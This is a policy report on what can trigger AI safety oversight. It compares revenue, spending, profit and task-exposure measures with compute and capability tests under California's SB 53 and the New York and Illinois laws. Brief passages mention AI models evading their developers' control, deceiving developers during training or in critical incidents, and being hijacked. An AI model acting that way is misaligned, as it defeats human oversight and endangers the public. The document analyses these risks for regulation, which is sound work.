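# Economic-Value Measures and Capability Measures as Triggers for AI Oversight

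## What an oversight trigger is and how to judge one

An oversight trigger is a rule that starts, raises or ends a safety obligation on an AI developer when some measured quantity passes a set value. The obligation may come from a law or from a company's own safety policy. Triggers exist because AI ranges from spam filters to models that might help someone make a biological weapon, and no regulator has the staff to examine all of it closely.

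Much of the disagreement over oversight triggers is about what to measure. Economic-value measures track what AI earns or replaces, such as a developer's revenue, the number of jobs lost to AI, or the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do. Capability measures come from testing what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Most existing laws use neither, relying instead on the amount of computation used in training. The choice of measure matters most for catastrophic risks (mass casualties, very large damage, or loss of control over AI systems), because a late or mistaken trigger may leave no chance to correct the error.

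### The parts of a trigger and its three jobs

An oversight trigger is a threshold plus the duty that follows from crossing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives entities above the value more scrutiny than those below it. In a well-known trigger from US banking law, the quantity is a bank's consolidated assets, the value is $250 billion, and the duty is closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. Thresholds are always somewhat crude, because most risks rise gradually and the rule has to use a quantity that someone can measure.

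Some triggers determine who is subject to a set of rules. Others require stronger safeguards from developers the rules already cover, and a third kind forbids a training run or a release.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, combines fixed thresholds with ones that companies set themselves. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that most of its duties apply only when a model exceeds a fixed threshold for training computation and its developer exceeds one for revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework that defines their own capability thresholds, in several tiers if they choose, and describes the protections they will apply based on the results of their assessments.

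Halting rules are so far mostly proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements and separates strict thresholds, above which training would be illegal, from regulated ones, above which it would need a license or monitoring. The four plans that give numbers set strict thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations of training computation. Two of those thresholds are below 10^26, the level at which California starts requiring disclosure.

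A measure can be good enough to trigger one kind of rule but not another. After a false alarm, a developer does some unnecessary paperwork under a coverage rule but loses the model under a halting rule. Heim and Koessler (2024) therefore argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that crude measures should trigger light and provisional duties, and that burdensome or final ones should wait for measures that track risk more closely.

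### Catastrophic risk as a legal term

SB 53 also says what the danger is. The text, which readers can find in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

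- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that people could already get in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The casualty figure was negotiated, and a California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 still put it at more than 100 deaths.

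The law's definition of catastrophic risk does not depend on wages, employment or market size. A model could meet it by helping a small group release a pathogen, even if the model were free, but not by putting a million people out of work. The definition covers only "frontier models", which the law identifies by training computation, so a model below that threshold cannot meet it however deadly the model is. A fair comparison of triggers has to drop this condition, because keeping it would make training computation the best trigger by definition.

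### Four families of measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort the available quantities into four families, and each has precedents outside AI.

Developer-level properties describe the company, such as its head count or revenue. US workplace-safety rules exempt firms with 10 or fewer employees from keeping some injury records. Cost-level properties describe what went into building the model, chiefly money and computation. The nearest precedent is the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. Model-level properties describe the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Product-safety law similarly limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Impact-level properties describe what happens once people use the model. The EU's Digital Services Act puts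 extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Economic-value measures therefore fall into two families, with revenue at the developer level and job losses at the impact level. Capability measures are model-level.

The California report's default is to choose a measure that fits the purpose of the regulation. If the aim is to spare startups, head count or revenue is enough. If the aim is to discourage misuse of dangerous capabilities, the rule should use test results for those capabilities. If the concern is large-scale disruption from adoption, it should use measures of impact. By that reasoning, a rule against catastrophic misuse should use model-level measures unless there is a reason to choose others.

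The paper expresses reservations about generic developer-level thresholds, because small companies can build influential and risky models while a huge firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. It gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer. A newer example is Moonshot AI, a startup with roughly 300 employees. The Decoder reported in 2026 that early assessments put Moonshot's Kimi K3 model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though behind the best American models.

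### Three practical tests

A measure that fits the purpose can still be unworkable. Bommasani and colleagues propose three checks.

**How early can the quantity be known?** Developers have to budget for training computation, so they can estimate it before training starts. Test results come only after development, and impact can be measured only after deployment. This timing limits which duties a trigger can impose. For example, a rule about how to handle training data cannot depend on a number that is unknown until the model is in use.

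**How measurable is it?** Some quantities are hard to measure, and experts have not agreed on how to measure others. Either problem can delay action while the parties argue about the measurement.

One test of a trigger is whether outsiders can verify that it has been met. An earlier AI rule in New York is a warning because it left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them, and many did nothing visible to comply.

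California has since put versions of all three into SB 53. Each year the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how soon developers can tell that they are covered, how simple this is to determine, and whether other parties can check it. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, and must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027.

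### Lag, distortion and blind spots

A workable measure can still fail to track catastrophic risk in several ways. *Lag* is the time between a system becoming dangerous and the measure registering it. *Distortion* is a change in the measure, or in behavior aimed at the measure, that does not reflect a change in risk. A *blind spot* is a kind of dangerous system or developer that the measure would never register.

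Lag is easiest to see by following one model through its life. The table lists the stages and the measures that attach to each.

| Stage | What a regulator could measure |
|---|---|
| Training | Computation or money that the training run uses |
| Capability | Results of tests for dangerous skills; general test scores; task exposure (the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do) |
| Internal use | How much faster the developer's own AI research goes with the model's help |
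| Release | Who can get the model, and whether they can download it |
| Adoption | Number of users |
| Revenue | The developer's sales |
| Effects on jobs | Jobs that disappear |

Task exposure ranks unusually high for an economic-value measure because it depends on what paid work AI could do, not on whether anyone uses AI to do it.

Danger can begin at the second stage. A thief can steal a model that has no customers, and a model can slip its developer's controls before the public has heard of it. SB 53 takes account of this by making large developers assess the risks of their own internal use. Suppose a startup finishes a model in March that can run a serious cyberattack, keeps it in-house until June, and passes an annual revenue line the following January. A test in March would catch it almost at once. The revenue rule would take ten months. (The sequence is only typical. A rich company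 may have passed the revenue line years before it builds anything dangerous, in which case the rule has no lag for that company at all.)

A trigger can distort behavior because any line gives companies an incentive to stay under it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that critics of SB 53 fear a "regulatory cliff", with companies training just under the computation line or arranging their business to stay under the revenue line, neither of which makes a model safer. Capability measures have the same problem. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without much changing what the model can do.

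Waiting longer makes up for a trigger's lag, but it doesn't help with a blind spot, which is a case the trigger can never detect. For example, a group that builds a dangerous model but sells nothing will never trigger a revenue rule.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 such chips a year. The EU's AI Act (text at ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, though regulators may also consider other criteria. California sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

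Compute is a practical trigger because developers know the figure early, they cannot easily cut it without making the model worse, and a cloud provider could in principle check it. Its connection to risk is looser. More compute brings lower loss, which is the error in a model's predictions; lower loss tends to bring more capability; and more capability tends to bring more risk. Although Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds, they call compute a very crude proxy because none of these three correlations is perfect.

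Several developments have weakened it further. One is better algorithms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP after about two and a half years. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) probably reduces the compute needed several-fold more. The same essay estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU's threshold, while its speculative estimate for OpenAI's comparable o1 is 4 × 10^25. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in late 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold too, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

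Models also use computation after training, when they work on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the thresholds in its survey of existing regimes counts computation used after training.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes the question of which activities to include in a compute count as unresolved. Heim and Koessler would include only the main training run, while the EU and California add later fine-tuning. Regulators also rely on developers' own reports of the total, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical check in the EU, the US or the UK.

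Efficient models can stay below a fixed compute threshold, but more and more models exceed it as training compute grows. In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The median forecast was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Models are reaching the EU's lower threshold sooner. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the European Commission, which can change the threshold, had not committed to doing so.

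For these reasons Heim and Koessler, and later Bommasani and colleagues, see compute as at most an easy-to-apply first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. It is suitable for deciding which models oversight should cover, but a poor basis for deciding what safeguards a particular model needs.

### Economic value against danger

Whether a trigger measures economic value or danger matters because either can be high while the other is low. In the grid below, danger means the capacity to cause the kinds of harm in California's definition.

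| | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| **High economic value** | A translation service with millions of paying users | A leading general-purpose model with expert hacking skills, on sale worldwide |
| **Low economic value** | A spam filter that a hobbyist runs on one mailbox | A model with expert hacking skills that anyone can download free |

An economic-value trigger classifies the hobbyist's filter and the leading model correctly, but it puts the translation service under needless scrutiny and misses the free download. Some real models already somewhat resemble the free download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest downloadable model on its cyber tests, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The trigger can also miss a leading company's newest model between the end of its training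 and the first customer's payment.

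## Revenue and spending thresholds

Revenue is the economic-value measure that lawmakers have written into frontier AI safety law. California adopted a $500 million threshold in 2025, and New York and Illinois copied it in 2026. The main alternative is a threshold based on a developer's spending, which earlier bills in California and New York used.

### California's two-part test

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

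Revenue alone never brings a company under the law. It only sorts the developers that training compute has already picked out into two tiers.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish a basic report at release (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions, a way to make contact) | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
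| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Internal use | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No extra duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework either |
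| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers; tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The penalty row weakens the others. A frontier developer below the revenue line that hides a serious incident breaks the law, but the law's civil penalty does not apply to it. (Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers only. The statute puts it on all of them.)

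### Where the $500 million came from

Until July 2025, SB 53 applied to any developer that had trained a model above the compute threshold, regardless of revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, records an amendment adding annual revenue of more than $100 million as a second condition. The committee wanted to avoid burdening smaller startups and to address doubts raised in the California Report about relying on compute alone. It took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had published nine days before the hearing.

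By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the law's weakening to tech industry lobbying.

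The stated reasons for both figures concern burden and politics. Neither is an estimate of the revenue at which a developer becomes dangerous.

The September version was broader in one respect, however. The July version would have exempted a developer with little revenue, whatever it had trained. The September version created the two tiers, so the same developer now has the basic duties in the table's middle column.

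### New York and Illinois

New York first used a spending threshold and later replaced it with a revenue threshold. The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applied to "large developers". The New York State Senate's published text defined these as developers that had trained at least one frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

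Hochul had signed the act on condition that the legislature would amend it, and she approved the new version on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue. It also removed two parts of the frontier model definition, a condition that the model cost more than $100 million in compute and a clause covering models distilled from a frontier model. The distillation clause explains the original act's low $5 million figure, since distilled models can be cheap to train.

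The amendment changed what the threshold measures as well as its amount. A lab that had spent $2 billion on training compute and sold nothing was a large developer under the original act but is in the lower tier under the amended one.

New York also places more requirements than California on developers above the revenue threshold. From January 1, 2027, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large companies that only use AI do not have to file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company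 that only hosts other developers' models or builds on them is not a frontier developer.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same threshold of $500 million in gross revenue, including affiliates. California settled on that figure while softening a disclosure bill, but Illinois also requires developers that meet it to have an independent audit every year. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

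### How well the case for revenue holds up

The usual argument for revenue thresholds is that safety duties cost money and companies with large sales can afford them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes developers in the upper tier as "better-resourced." But revenue doesn't account for a company's expenses or its funding from investors. A lab with $600 million in sales may be losing money, and a lab with no sales may have raised billions.

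The compute threshold already screens for resources. By Heim and Koessler's figure for one A100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 88 million chip-hours at full rated speed. At an assumed rent of $1 per chip-hour, that costs $88 million before salaries or failed runs. A developer that can afford this can also afford a few people to write a safety framework. The case for a revenue test will get stronger as computing gets cheaper. If the same training run one day costs $5 million, many small firms will cross the compute threshold, and a revenue test would spare them a real burden.

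Another argument for revenue thresholds is that revenue is easy to check when a company is listed on a stock exchange, because accountants audit it. But many AI developers are private, and private companies in the US generally do not have to publish accounts. SB 53 does not require developers to declare their revenue, so outsiders in California may have to rely on press reports to know who is in the upper tier. New York's regulator will have to publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements. The list will show which developers accept that the law covers them, but it will not identify any that should have filed and did not.

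A revenue test is best at protecting startups. It leaves a young company free of the heavier duties until it has substantial sales, and the affiliate rule keeps a large company from claiming the same relief for a small subsidiary. But the California Report warned that small companies can build risky models too. The California Legislature concedes in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, with its size test, in 2025, but a year earlier he had vetoed its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones that bill targeted, or more so.

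Revenue indicates reasonably well which companies can afford to meet expensive requirements, at least where their accounts are public, but it poorly predicts whose model could cause a catastrophe.

### How late a revenue test comes

Suppose a lab has annualized revenue of $50 million on January 1, 2026, and that figure grows steadily at a rate of tenfold a year. Growth this fast is unusual, but in February 2026 Anthropic announced annualized revenue of $14 billion and said it had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years.

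After t years the lab's rate is 50 × 10^t million dollars. Its revenue for 2026 is the sum of that rate over the year:

50 × (10 − 1) / ln 10 ≈ 50 × 3.91 ≈ $195 million

The lab's revenue grows tenfold in each later year. The table shows the lab's status under SB 53 each January, assuming its revenue also grew tenfold in 2025.

| Date | Yearly rate | Revenue in the preceding calendar year | Large frontier developer? |
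|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | $50 million | about $20 million | No |
| January 1, 2027 | $500 million | about $195 million | No |
| January 1, 2028 | $5 billion | about $1.95 billion | Yes |

The lab's annualized revenue reaches $500 million at the end of 2026, but the lab doesn't enter the upper tier until January 2028, when that rate is ten times as high. Although its 2027 sales pass $500 million in early July, its tier doesn't change until January because the law counts only completed calendar years. In Illinois, its first audit duty would begin about three months after it enters the upper tier.

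The delay depends partly on when in the calendar year a lab's revenue rate passes $500 million. With tenfold annual growth, a lab has to start the year at an annualized revenue rate of about $128 million to collect $500 million by the end of December. A lab that starts just above that level enters the upper tier about five months after its rate passes $500 million. One that starts just below it waits about 17 months, by which time its rate is nearly $13 billion. The wait is similar for a lab that doubles every year, at roughly six to 18 months, but that lab's rate is at most about $1.4 billion when the heavier duties arrive.

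These delays count from the day the lab's sales rate passes the revenue threshold. The delay would be two years if counted from the day the lab finished a dangerous model, January 1, 2026. During that time the lab would have the basic duties if it was over the compute threshold, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state what it had learned about its internal use of the model.

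Lawmakers could shorten the lag and still use revenue as the trigger. The original $100 million threshold would have put this lab in the upper tier on January 1, 2027, a year sooner. Keeping the threshold at $500 million but multiplying the latest quarter's sales by four would do so around April 1, 2027. Neither change would capture a developer whose sales never grow.

### Developers with little or no revenue

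Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a well-funded lab without sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024, and the company said then that it would do nothing else until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion, but money from investors does not count as revenue. The revenue of backers such as Alphabet and Nvidia does not count either, because a minority investor without control is not an affiliate. If the company kept to its plan, it could train the most capable model in the world and still be in California's lower tier. New York's original spending test would have applied to it once it had spent $100 million on compute for frontier models.

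Companies that sell their work can also fall far below the $500 million revenue threshold. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of downloadable models, published accounts before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai reported revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) for 2024 and 191 million yuan ($27 million) for the first half of 2025. MiniMax reported $30.5 million for 2024 and $53.4 million for the first nine months of 2025. To pass $500 million for 2025, Z.ai would have needed more than 15 times as much revenue in the second half of the year as in the first. It was therefore almost certainly not a large frontier developer in 2026, even though Epoch AI ranked its GLM-5.3 as the strongest downloadable model on cyber tests that year.

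These laws can apply to companies in China. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three state laws as applying to any developer whose models people in those states can use. Cooley is more cautious about California, whose law sets no territorial limit and whose courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state. For a company like Z.ai, low revenue is a more certain exemption than location. Compute may also exempt it, since it has no duties under SB 53 at all if its models used fewer than 10^26 operations.

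The state has even less information about a model that stays inside the company. SB 53 requires a release report only on "deployment", which means making a model available to a third party. A developer below the revenue threshold that uses its model only in-house therefore does not have to publish a report about it, nor does it have to send the state summaries of internal risk. The main provisions that still apply are the duty to report critical incidents and the protection for whistleblowers. Critical incidents involve death, injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The state might not learn that such a model exists until one of these incidents happens or an employee reports a concern.

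### What moves revenue without moving risk

California counts all of a company's revenue, whatever it sells. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family of downloadable AI models, reported about $137 billion for the year to March 2025, mostly from online shopping and cloud services. If it trains a model above the compute threshold, it immediately becomes a large frontier developer. Z.ai could train an equally capable model and remain in the lower tier, only because it lacks Alibaba's shopping sales. A company could also change tiers by selling a division unrelated to AI.

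Accounting choices can matter nearly as much. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a lab's model through a cloud provider's online store, and the provider keeps a quarter. The lab's revenue is $600 million if it counts as the seller, but if the provider does, the lab may record only the $450 million it receives and fall below the threshold. Under US accounting rules, the answer turns on which company controls the service before the customer gets it, and that can depend on how the two companies word their contract. SB 53 refers to "gross revenues" without defining them. The phrase suggests the higher figure, but a lab close to the threshold would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower one.

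Price has a similar effect. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from it, however many people use it, so a revenue test makes the developer look smaller the more freely it distributes the model. Yet free release makes a dangerous model harder to control, because nobody can recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

Companies may also deliberately stay below a threshold, and economists have good evidence of this from other fields. In France, many labor laws begin to apply at 50 employees. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at the threshold. It estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would, and that the total loss was 3.4% of GDP in its main case. *Under the Radar* (Almunia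 and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) studied a threshold more like California's. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue, and companies cluster just under that figure to avoid the monitoring.

Few AI labs would probably do the same for now. SB 53's largest penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of $500 million, and most of the duties are paperwork, so turning away customers would cost far more than complying. Fast-growing labs also spend little time just below the threshold. If a lab's sales grow tenfold a year, its annual sales rate rises from $400 million to $500 million in about five weeks. A company growing 10% a year would take more than two years, so it would have more reason to hold its sales below the threshold.

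A cheaper way to avoid the threshold is to delay sales. A lab on track for $505 million in annual revenue could move $6 million of sales from December to January and put off entering the upper tier for a year. The incentive to do this grows as states attach heavier duties to the same threshold, as Illinois has done with audits.

### Spending instead of revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a trigger based on how much a company spends on AI. They argue more generally for entity-based regulation, meaning rules that apply to a company because of the kind of company it is and that cover all its risky activities. Banks and insurers already work under such rules because their products change too quickly for a regulator to approve each one.

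Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The spending must go toward models trained on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of reaching or surpassing typical human ability across many kinds of task. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they say lawmakers could change it or count only spending on compute.

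The main argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that companies change more slowly. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to produce synthetic training data, and their answers go out of date as methods change. Annual research spending is easier for a generalist legislator to understand. Some dangers also come from the company rather than from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to screen an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A regulator that covers the company can ask about these dangers directly.

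Another advantage of spending over revenue is that labs spend before they earn, so a spending threshold can cover them sooner. If the imaginary lab above had raised enough money to plan $1.2 billion of research in 2026, the planning clause would have covered it from that January, two years before California's upper tier. The clause would apply even if the lab never sold anything or let outsiders use its models.

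Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. One is that a developer could evade the threshold by dividing its research among several companies so that none spends $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this in other areas, for example by treating companies under common control as one bank or one employer. By their count, only five to ten US firms are at the frontier, so an attempt to split one up would be obvious. This reply is convincing, though limited, and SB 53's affiliate rule already groups companies in much the same way in a single sentence.

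It does not deal with disputes about what counts as research spending. A company that buys $3 billion of chips might record the cost over several years and use the same chips for both research and paying customers. Depending on how the rule counts these costs, the company's research spending for that year could be above $1 billion or well below it. Research budgets are also less public than sales, and the planning clause would require a regulator to see internal budgets. A spending test would need its own detailed accounting rules, which would make it less simple.

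The other objection is underinclusion, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call perhaps the more concerning. If dangerous abilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and the developers of those models might spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules might then be inadequate, but argue that they would still be necessary because the leading firms would keep creating risks that nobody else does, such as new forms of deception by AI systems during training. They admit that they have no very good answer for other developers, but they discuss a second set of rules for firms just behind the frontier, limits on who may possess powerful models (which they think would threaten personal liberty), and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

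According to its accounts, Z.ai spent about 2.2 billion yuan ($300 million) on research and development in 2024, roughly seven times its revenue. A spending test would cover such a developer much sooner than a revenue test with the same dollar figure, but a $1 billion spending threshold would still not have covered Z.ai that year.

SB 1047 used cost more narrowly, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The cost condition was a late addition. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that critics expected the price of computing to fall until the compute threshold covered many ordinary models, and a fixed dollar amount was meant to prevent that.

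A cost threshold for each model keeps regulators' attention on the most expensive projects, but it stops covering a given capability as that capability becomes cheap, which is also when more people can obtain it. Suppose a model costs $120 million to train today and the cost of computing then halves. A developer could train an identical model for $60 million, and the law would not apply to it, although it would be just as dangerous. New York's original act avoided part of this problem by adding up a developer's compute spending over time, since a running total cannot fall.

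| Rule | What must exceed the line | Can it put a lab with no sales under its main duties? | When a developer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | $100 million to train one model, plus 10^26 operations | Yes | When it budgets for training |
| RAISE Act as first signed | $100 million in total on compute for frontier models | Yes | As it spends the money |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois act | $500 million in last year's gross revenue, plus the compute line | No | When the year's sales are known |
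| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | $1 billion on AI research, last year or planned for this year | Yes | When it sets its yearly budget |

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a law could combine two thresholds by requiring developers to meet either one or both. SB 53 requires both for its upper tier, so a developer avoids the heavier duties if it falls below either threshold. Allowing research spending to count as an alternative to revenue would extend those duties to well-funded labs with no product while still exempting small startups.

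### A profit test in a private contract

Profit comes even later than revenue, and at least one important AI agreement reportedly relied on it. OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, its largest early investor, limited Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed the year before to define AGI financially, as systems capable of generating the maximum total profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

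This was a commercial term and not a safety rule, but it shows the difficulty of using a financial measure to judge capability. If the test meant profits actually earned, a company making $10 billion a year in profit would need ten years to meet it. If it meant profits that a system could earn, as the word "capable" implies, whether the test was met would depend on a forecast, and the two companies had opposite interests in its result.

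Microsoft and OpenAI changed the arrangement in October 2025. Under the terms announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The new terms also reduced the consequences of that verification. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not the panel had confirmed AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI before then.

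## Task exposure and tests of paid work

Task exposure counts work that AI could do or substantially speed up, so unlike revenue and profit, it can rise before AI has sold anything. Economists use it to study which workers AI might affect. None of the laws described above uses it as a trigger, but a legislator who wanted an earlier economic threshold than revenue could use economists' figures.

### How raters score a task

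Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the best-known exposure ratings. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs for a piece of work without lowering its quality. Quality counted as equal if whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Each item got one of three labels:

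- E0 (no exposure): the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1 (direct exposure): the model alone, used through something like a chat window, halves the time.
- E2 (exposure through software): the model alone does not halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% line is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters could apply it easily.

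They combine the labels into three scores. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, and zeta counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. Beta, the score they prefer, gives E2 tasks half weight because somebody still has to invest in the extra software:

β = (share of tasks rated E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks rated E2)

If a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, its exposure is 20% by alpha, 40% by beta and 60% by zeta.

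The widely quoted estimate that 19% of US workers have jobs in which at least half of the tasks are exposed is based on the beta score. With human raters, the figure was 3% for the model alone and up to 49% when possible additional software was fully counted. Legislators who set a limit on "exposed tasks" would have to specify which score they meant, and the higher scores depend on the raters' guesses about software that had not yet been built.

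The exposure ratings also do not measure labor substitution, because they do not distinguish between a tool that lets an accountant work twice as fast and a system that replaces the accountant.

### Exposure in usage records

Usage records show which of these tasks people give to AI. In March 2026 Anthropic combined the two kinds of evidence in a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and if Anthropic's model, Claude, does enough of it in work settings. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works alongside Claude gets half weight. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

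The results are far below the 2023 ratings. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were exposed in theory and 33% in observed use. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none.

Slow adoption explains part of the gap. Raters marked authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a human check can hold back the use of a model able to do the work.

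Observed exposure may be a better guide for labor policy than the 2023 ratings. Anthropic found that US government forecasts of job growth were slightly lower for occupations with more observed exposure, but found no such link for the 2023 ratings alone. Observed exposure is a worse trigger for oversight of catastrophic risk, though, because a model registers no exposure until people use it for work, which brings back much of the lag of a revenue test. Anthropic's figures also cover only Claude, so they leave out models that other developers keep in-house or that people download and run on their own machines.

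### Two tests of paid work

Researchers have also begun to give models professional work and have people judge the results. Such a test is a capability measure, because testers run the model, but its tasks come from work that employers or clients pay for.

OpenAI's test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, favoring occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, modeling them on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a client of a medical equipment maker. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

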